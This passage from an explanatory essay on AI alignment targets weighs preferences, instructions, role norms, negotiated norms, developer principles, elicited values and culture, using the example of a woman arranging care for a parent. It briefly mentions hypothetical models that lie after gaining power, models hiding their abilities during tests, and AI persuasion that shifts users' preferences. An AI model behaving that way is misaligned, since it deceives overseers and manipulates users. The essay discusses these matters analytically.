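Epistemic integrity separates the cases better. The advertisement fails if it leads viewers to expect several nurses at night when the home has only one on duty. The teacher passes by teaching accurately, and the assistant by telling Mara about the nurse. The constraint also matters because the persuasion experiments suggest that Mara would not notice false claims herself. But it applies only to factual claims, and a picture of a rested daughter might not contain any.

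Empowerment helps with that gap. The care home would fail a test of empowerment if it pressed Mara to pay a large deposit before she knew what she wanted, while the assistant could suggest a trial month before she gives up her job. Most teachers would pass, but not one who steered every pupil towards a single career.

None of the constraints directly requires the system to disclose whose interests it serves. A chain of care homes could pay for an assistant that told Mara only true things, shifted her preferences slightly and left her satisfied. Mara's grandmother differed from the hypnotist largely because she acted openly and Mara could hear from others. A sixth constraint could require that Mara can find out who gains from the advice and easily get advice from someone else.

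Kanwal and Tran do not claim that their list is the only correct one. They acknowledge that comparing a system against no intervention works badly when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. They also leave open how to measure preferences and how much influence is too much, so a developer would have to decide both before applying the constraints. But they suggest that the requirements become stricter as a system's influence grows, so a spelling checker would not face the scrutiny that a daily companion needs.

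### What differs from a school or a newspaper

Human institutions have always shaped values, often deliberately. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools teach tolerance and self-control, and health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. Such influence can last, as with the differences between East and West Germans that were still visible decades after reunification. Most of the effect of a conversation with AI disappeared within months, so on current evidence a single conversation is a much weaker influence than a school or a state. The case for treating AI differently depends on its scale, its ability to adapt to one person, and who controls it.

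Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week. Suppose 10,000 teachers each lean one way or the other on a question, typically by 5 points. If their leanings are independent, they nearly cancel out, and the average is about 0.05 points. If everyone instead learns from one model with a 5-point bias, the whole population is exposed to that bias. A national broadcaster can have this effect too, but it cannot hold a separate conversation with every listener. *Artificial Influence* (2023) adds that AI systems do not tire, often cost less than people, and can generate many replies and pick the one most likely to persuade.

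An AI system can also adapt a conversation to the person in it. Mara's brother can see a billboard and object to it, but he will never know if her assistant brings up care homes on mornings after she has slept badly. *Artificial Influence* describes a health assistant that could learn from all its patients how often to remind each one to exercise. The evidence that adapting to individuals gives AI more influence is weaker than the evidence that scale does, because Hackenburg and colleagues trace most of AI's success to the amount of information it supplies, which requires no personal knowledge.

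Who owns an AI system matters even if everyone can use it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI companies could influence a dispute by deciding which positions their models will argue for. They also note that cheap persuasion might help small charities compete with richer rivals. Even then, the charities would depend on the companies that supply the models. If Mara and her brother both consult the same assistant, its owner can influence both sides of their argument, and the assistant won't give either of them arguments for a position the owner has excluded.

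## What AI could be aligned to if preferences are a poor target

Mara's preferences depend on how someone asks for them, her family taught her many of them, and her assistant may be changing them. It can seem that nothing is left for the assistant to be aligned to. The sceptical argument has three premises:

1. An AI system can be aligned only if there is a determinate target, meaning one that settles what the system should do.
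2. Human values are the only candidate.
3. Human values are not determinate.

If all three are true, alignment is impossible.

### Two versions of the argument

Vinding, in *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, defends the third premise by pointing out that people disagree about fundamental questions and that their answers often have opposite practical implications. Some philosophers think the future should ideally contain no sentient beings, while others think it should contain a very large number. Any single goal for a machine would therefore conflict strongly with the values of a significant fraction of humanity.

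His other argument is that even a single person cannot have precise preferences about everything in the world, because a brain holds far less information than an exact description of the world would require. Still less can she have precise preferences about future dilemmas that nobody has thought of. Predicting what she would say about those dilemmas is unreliable, because a little new information can reverse her view. Vinding switched from classical to negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering, after encountering a modest number of new arguments. He compares predicting a person's views on future dilemmas to predicting what she will think, twenty years from now, of dishes made from ingredients that do not yet exist.

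Limited storage does not by itself limit how many options a person can rank, because a short rule such as "cheaper is better" can rank any number of them. Vinding's argument therefore also requires that people's values are not short rules of this kind, which the experiments on preference reversals make plausible. Mara, for example, cares about closeness, money and sleep but has no formula for combining them.

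Arvan (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American. His argument could hold even if Mara's values were perfectly definite, because he doubts that developers can ever find out which goals a model has learned. He compares the rule "tell humans the truth" with a rule to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Everything the model did before that date would fit both rules. There are infinitely many rules of the second kind, and tests can cover only a tiny part of the situations a model may encounter. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar problem with inferring a person's values from her behaviour.

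The date in Arvan's example has passed, but any later date would work. The weak step in his argument is inferring from infinitely many possible rules that we can have no reliable knowledge of which one a system follows. Suppose that the honest rule has a probability of 0.9, one deceptive rule has 0.05, the next has 0.025, and so on, halving each time. All the deceptive rules together then have a probability of only 0.1. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and Arvan argues that deception is a serious possibility because models can recognise tests and have hidden their abilities. But this evidence is about particular systems and could improve or get worse. Arvan also thinks that policing, incentives and social pressure can make AI systems behave in adequately aligned ways, as they do with people. People could also be following a rule that changes next January, so he evidently accepts something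 short of proof.

### Does the target have to be complete?

A forum reply to *Why the AI alignment problem might be unsolvable* objects that alignment never meant making a system agree with all of humanity about everything, which is certainly impossible and "not news". Vinding similarly concedes that people can still build machines and institutions around rough rules that compromise between opposed values, though he thinks this is the most anyone can achieve. He concludes that alignment can't be precise, so a good deal of rough alignment may still be possible.

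An AI could be aligned to a partial target. An assistant could act on Mara's firm preferences, such as the one against leaving her parent alone, and ask her about the rest. Nearly every system of values also rules out most of the outcomes people fear from AI, such as a machine that kills everyone or one that stops feeding Mara's parent to save money. Vinding gives the example of philosophers who want an empty future, so agreement about human extinction is not quite universal. But someone can want no more births without wanting a machine to kill people already alive.

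People who agree on which outcomes are disasters may still disagree about how much to give up to avoid them. Mara and her brother both want their parent to be safe. If the parent has a 2% chance of a bad fall each month at home, the chance over a year is about 21%. Mara might accept that risk so that her parent can stay independent, while her brother might call it neglect. A system that only had to prevent disasters would still need to know which risks were acceptable.

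The third premise may also set too strict a standard for determinacy. A comment on *A case for AI alignment being difficult* argues that human values do not naturally take the form of a utility function, but that language models may already represent them well as concepts because they have learned from so much human writing. Training would then only have to give those concepts priority. People can similarly recognise cruelty in an unfamiliar case without having ranked every possible act. However, a model can understand a concept and not act on it, and concepts have unclear boundaries. A model that understood "home" as well as Mara does would be just as unsure what the word meant for a parent with dementia.

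Most practical proposals reject the remaining premise, that human values are the only candidate target. They replace Mara's preferences with something else, but each still needs some human values to work.

### Following instructions

The simplest alternative is for an assistant to do what its user says. In a reply to *Alignment paradox and a request for harsh criticism*, a forum commenter argues that it is easier to specify "do what this person meant by what he tells you" than to specify human values. The user can also change his mind and tell the system to shut down. An assistant that misunderstood Mara's values would therefore do limited damage if she noticed in time and it obeyed her order to stop.

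To do "what this person meant", an assistant still needs to know something about human values, for instance that people do not usually want a care home that has just failed an inspection. But it needs this knowledge for only one request at a time, and it can ask the person when it is unsure, so it needs much less than a complete ranking of everything she might care about.

Mara's inconsistent preferences would still lead to conflicting instructions. She might tell the assistant to book the care home after reading a price list, cancel after seeing a family photograph, and book again the next day. An assistant that obeyed each instruction immediately could cost her a deposit. It might wait a day before any large payment, but someone has to choose that rule, because Mara's instructions don't include it. Her instructions are also no safer from outside influence than her preferences. An assistant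 could talk her into choosing the care home and then book it because she told it to.

Obedience also fails to protect people other than the user. The same commenter warns that severe conflicts could follow if many people each controlled a very powerful system. On a small scale, Mara might tell her assistant to reserve a room while her brother tells his to frighten their parent into refusing it. Both assistants would be following instructions. To prevent this, developers need to limit what a user may ask for, and those limits have to come from somewhere other than the user.

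### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* takes such limits from the role that a system performs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues begin with four assumptions that they attribute to most work on alignment and then reject:

- People act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function that represents their preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, the average value of an action's possible results weighted by their probabilities, and designers should build or analyse AI systems accordingly.
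- To align a system with one person is to make it satisfy her preferences.
- To align a system with many people is to make it satisfy their combined preferences.

The experiments on incoherence count against the first assumption. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute the second, arguing that an agent can be rational without a single ranking of all options, so designers could build tools whose preferences are coherent only within a limited task. They accept that the third assumption works for such tasks. Someone buying groceries or planning a trip will usually trade quality against cost without much trouble, and a reward model can learn how she does it. The model cannot learn from these choices what she wants across her whole life, because her preferences change and depend on context and on other people.

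The fourth assumption has a formal argument behind it, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that everyone's preferences fit a utility function, that the system's do too, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. If people also share the same beliefs about the facts, the system's utility for an outcome *x* must be a weighted sum of theirs:

*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*).

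Suppose Mara values the care home at 0.8 and the spare room at 0.3, while her brother values them at 0.1 and 0.9. If each sibling has a weight of one half, the spare room scores 0.60 and the care home 0.45. If Mara counts twice as much as her brother, because she would be doing the caring, the care home scores about 0.57 and the spare room 0.50. The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued that they should be equal, because someone who did not know which of the two she would become should treat both as equally likely. The calculation also assumes that the siblings' numbers share a scale and that each sibling has a coherent ranking.

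Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have Mara's assistant meet the standards of a good assistant rather than match her preferences. They suggest some possible standards. A good assistant does not assume that it knows what she wants, or that what she wants in one setting carries over to another. When options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice without pretending to know which is better. It understands her values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and lets them develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people, and might refuse to harm them for her.

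They argue that existing training methods already work partly this way. Companies usually ask raters whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they personally want it. Mara could judge that an answer explains a subsidy clearly even if she is too rich to qualify for it. Her rating is then evidence about a standard for good answers, and that standard is the alignment target. This better describes what many raters do, though they still disagree about what "harmless" means.

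The role suits Mara's hesitation, since the assistant no longer needs to extract a ranking that she may not have. But people also learn from others what to expect of an assistant. One family might expect it to involve an aunt in a decision about a parent, while another would see that as a breach of privacy. The standards can conflict too. An assistant that puts Mara's values ahead of her requests must decide whether her wish for sleep is a value, like her sense of duty, or a passing preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not claim to have a definitive list of standards, and think that society will have to decide on them. But this is a smaller question, because people who will never agree on what children owe their parents can still agree that an assistant should not hide the price of a care home.

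### Norms that people negotiate

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected by a kind of AI system should negotiate its norms, such as rules of the road for self-driving cars. A system that tried to satisfy the combined preferences of humanity would require an impossible amount of computation, and no company or government would have an incentive to build it impartially. Norms are less demanding because people can accept the same rule for different reasons, and a system has to learn a limited set of constraints instead of billions of people's preference rankings.

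Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that what counts as appropriate depends on a community's conventions and on the situation. On their account, a system can therefore learn how to behave in each setting without first finding values that all of humanity shares. For example, people can recognize that a joke suited to a comedy club may be out of place at a funeral without resolving a moral disagreement.

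Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, add that norms must be open to revision, because culture and experience shape values, and people's behaviour shapes those values in turn. They recommend systems of several agents that can reason about one another's values and negotiate. In their example, planners, developers, campaigners and residents disagree about how a city should use its land. Each group comments on a first plan, the groups negotiate changes, and the planner revises the plan. This is a position paper that proposes a direction for research and reports no results.

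Negotiation does not have to give everyone's wishes equal weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, and suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. For judgements about harm, designers might give more weight to the people most at risk. In Mara's family, that would favour her parent, whom she did not consult for any of her three answers.

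People may not agree on which norms a system should follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that it could follow norms that people would have agreed to, and that each group could use its own system where this hardly affects outsiders. They accept that disagreement is more dangerous when one group's system can seriously harm another group, and hope that people will at least negotiate minimal safety standards. The appeal to hypothetical agreement is the least convincing reply, because it raises the same problem as idealised preferences. People might have accepted any of several agreements, depending on who spoke first and what would happen if the talks failed.

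Social shaping can enter through both. If everyone assumes Mara will do the caring when the talks fail, her brother can hold out for a small share of the work. She might accept his terms voluntarily, but they would still reflect a family rule about daughters. Negotiators can also be wrong about each other's views, like the Saudi men who underestimated how many of their neighbours approved of women working. Negotiators who make this mistake could sincerely agree on a norm that most of them privately reject. An anonymous survey before the talks would help correct that mistake, but not unequal bargaining power.

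### Principles written by developers

In practice, AI companies write many of the norms themselves. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model uses written principles to criticise and revise its own answers and then to compare answers, which replaces some of the human ratings. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes in ordinary language how its models should behave and ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of a business that builds a product on the model, then the user's, within limits that OpenAI sets. If a chain of care homes supplied Mara's assistant under these rules, the chain's instructions would come before hers, within those limits.

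Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, call this approach "values-as-text". They object that such documents don't specify what values are or how they fit together, so the model has to interpret the words. Their examples of what can go wrong include AI moderators that ban members of a minority for reclaiming a slur, and developers who must keep patching vague principles that fail in new contexts. These examples illustrate the problem but do not show how common it is.

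A text can have more structure than this criticism suggests, because its writers can define their terms and give reasons. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic explains its reasons for many of its principles and generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. Reasons help a model apply a principle to cases the writers did not foresee. They also leave more to the model's judgement, so two versions of a model could interpret the same text differently.

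Written principles depend heavily on human values, since every line reflects somebody's view of what matters. They can also be incoherent, as when a principle about respecting the user's choices conflicts with one about protecting vulnerable people. If Mara has chosen a care home for her parent, who begs not to go, the text must either rank the two principles or leave the model to weigh them. The writers' upbringing also matters, because a few people at one company write rules that affect millions of users. But one advantage of a published document over a reward model is that Mara can read it, see which principle worked against her, and complain.

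### Values gathered by interview

Developers could also ask the public what the principles should be. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* describes a process called moral graph elicitation, in which a language model interviews people about what they value in a particular situation. Participants also vote on which of the values described are wiser for that situation, and their votes link the values in a "moral graph". Developers could then train a model to act on the values judged wisest.

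Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive prompts, including one that asked for advice about abortion. 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top, although nobody had defined in advance who counted as an expert.

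These figures are encouraging for such divisive subjects, but they only measure satisfaction with the process. A person can feel well represented by a summary that a fluent interviewer suggested to her, just as some participants in the choice-blindness experiments defended altered answers. To find out whether the interviews recorded lasting values, the researchers would have to interview the same people again, preferably with a different interviewer. The trial also ended before any model was trained, so it does not show whether a model would behave as the graph recommends. The participants who found the result fair were American, and people in other countries may disagree.

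The method avoids some of the trouble with preferences. It asks about one situation at a time, so it doesn't need a ranking that holds in every situation. It also asks what people pay attention to when they choose. Mara and her brother might discover that they both care whether their parent feels at home, and that they differ mainly about where that would be. But votes about which value is wiser could still form a cycle, as majority preferences can, and people learned their ideas of wisdom from their families.

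In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues extended this line of work, arguing that aligning a system with its user or operator is not enough if the institutions around it pursue something else. For example, a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement score for a recommender system, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for investors. Nobody can tell from the revenue whether the person found any connection. The paper proposes full-stack alignment, which would jointly align AI systems and institutions with what people value.

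To do this, they want "thick models of value", which would be structured representations of what people care about, including their reasons and shared norms. These models should separate lasting values from fads, addictions and social pressure, represent shared goals, and apply values to new situations. For example, when a user asks about her health, an assistant might infer that she wants vitality and joy, not just the longest possible life. Edelman and colleagues compare the constraints to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone says.

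The comparison is only partly convincing. Philosophers have not agreed on how to tell a value from social pressure, so any method that separates them takes a side. Mara's guilt about care homes could be a value she learned from her grandmother or pressure from her relatives. Edelman and colleagues would look at whether she would endorse it on reflection, but a person may endorse whatever shaped her, and reflection may lead to more than one answer. They are right that preferences face the same difficulty, since choosing which questions to ask people already requires a theory of what values are. They say the work on thick models is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Several of these researchers also wrote *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* and the paper on moral graphs, so the agreement between these proposals is not independent support for them.

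### Culture as a target

AI could also be aligned to the culture of the people who use it. Researchers commonly measure cultural alignment by comparing a model's answers to survey questions with those of people in different countries. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether such comparisons are reliable. The five models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

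In one test, researchers reversed the order of the four answers to each question, or changed whether the model replied with a label or the full text of an answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. That movement is smaller than it sounds. One step between answers is a third of the scale, so the average moves by about 0.11 if a third of the answers shift one step in the same direction. The countries' averages were also close together, which made their standard deviation easier to exceed. But if format changes a model's answers by more than countries typically differ, the test cannot show whose culture the model matches.

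The problem persisted in more realistic tasks. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked for ratings of the results. The ratings changed with the role assigned in the prompt, such as hiring manager or job applicant, and with whether the prompt included a request for reasons. For the contrast between long-term and short-term orientation, ratings clustered at 4 out of 5 without that request and spread across the whole scale with it.

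Khan and colleagues also tested whether a match on some values predicts a match on others. When they grouped countries by only a few of six standard cultural dimensions, the groups matched those based on all six only slightly better than chance. This was true of the human data as well as the models' answers, so the problem is with culture as a target, not just with the models. An assistant that shared Mara's compatriots' views on authority could still be wrong about their views on family.

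Telling a model which culture to represent did not work well either. When the prompt asked for answers typical of a particular country, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far apart as the 15 countries' answers. A prompt optimised on half of the questions reduced this ratio to 1.94 on the other half. Part of the gap may arise because a country's figure is an average, which hides differences between people, while a model gives a single answer.

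Khan and colleagues' last experiment re-examined a report that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The original study had made the model choose between two options. When they offered a scale with a neutral midpoint instead, GPT-4o chose the midpoint in every comparison. When they removed the midpoint, unequal preferences reappeared. The model may have given neutral answers only because it was trained to, so those answers do not prove that it treats lives equally in other tasks. But a forced choice can make a model appear to have a ranking, just as it can when Mara has to tick one of two boxes.

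An anthropologist might reply that surveys are a poor way to learn a culture. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) questions three assumptions behind alignment research: that researchers can infer values from behaviour and put numbers on them, that those numbers capture what matters, and that values make good targets for optimisation. She uses the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a wink. A camera records the same movement whether someone winks, twitches or parodies a wink, and only a person who knows the situation can tell the difference. Mara's pick from the price list is ambiguous in the same way.

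The best example in the paper is the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's study of cockfights in Bali. A man might bet a large part of his yearly income, at even odds, on a bird that is plainly weaker. An economist would call this a mistake, but the man is knowingly betting to show loyalty and save face. An AI system that corrected such "errors" would remove part of what he values. This illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's point that we cannot tell a person's biases from their goals by behaviour alone.

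Schmer-Galunder's objection to optimisation is less persuasive. She argues that optimisation assumes more is always better, whereas courage, for instance, requires the right amount of risk. But a designer can write a goal that peaks at a moderate amount. Her stronger argument is that optimisation neglects whatever the goal leaves out. Eighteenth-century German foresters planted trees in rows to maximise timber, and cleared the undergrowth that had kept the soil healthy. The damage became visible only generations later. An assistant that maximised the safety of Mara's parent could similarly end all visits and take away the stairs and kitchen knives, though these made the parent's life worth living.

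She recommends giving affected communities more authority to interpret their own values, protecting what resists optimisation, and considering effects on later generations. The paper is conceptual, with no data or procedure, and she admits that anthropological fieldwork, which can take one to three years, is impractical here. It is unclear who would speak for a community. If Mara's aunt spoke for hers, the assistant would learn the rule about daughters but might never learn that Mara dreads it.

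### Mara's request

Suppose Mara asks her assistant to help arrange care for her parent. The assistant knows how she answered the survey, what she told her friend and what she chose from the price list. A week later, she tells it to book the care home. The table shows what the assistant might do under each alternative target.

| Target | When she first asks | When she says to book the home |
|---|---|---|
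| Her instructions | Asks what she wants it to arrange | Books it |
| Norms for an assistant | Sets out the options, including subsidised carers, without claiming to know which is best | Mentions that only one nurse is on duty at night, then books it if she still wants it |
| Negotiated norms | Suggests that she, her brother and their parent agree on how to decide | Checks that their parent has had a say |
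| Developers' principles | Gives whatever help the company's text favours, such as balanced information | Books it, unless the text puts her parent's objections first |
| Values from interviews | Asks what matters most to her about the decision and looks for options that fit | Asks whether the home serves the value she named |
| Her culture | Starts from what people in her country expect of grown children | May remind her that daughters usually take their parents in |

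An assistant that followed Mara's culture would serve her worst if she disagreed with the culture's rule, because it would add to the pressure she already feels from her relatives. One that asked about her values could help more. If she had said that she wanted her parent to feel at home, the question might lead her to reconsider visiting carers. But if she had already thought about this and the assistant kept asking, it would get in her way, and her interview would not show when it should stop. The obedient assistant would never annoy her this way, but it might book a care home with one night nurse without mentioning that, because she had not told it to check.
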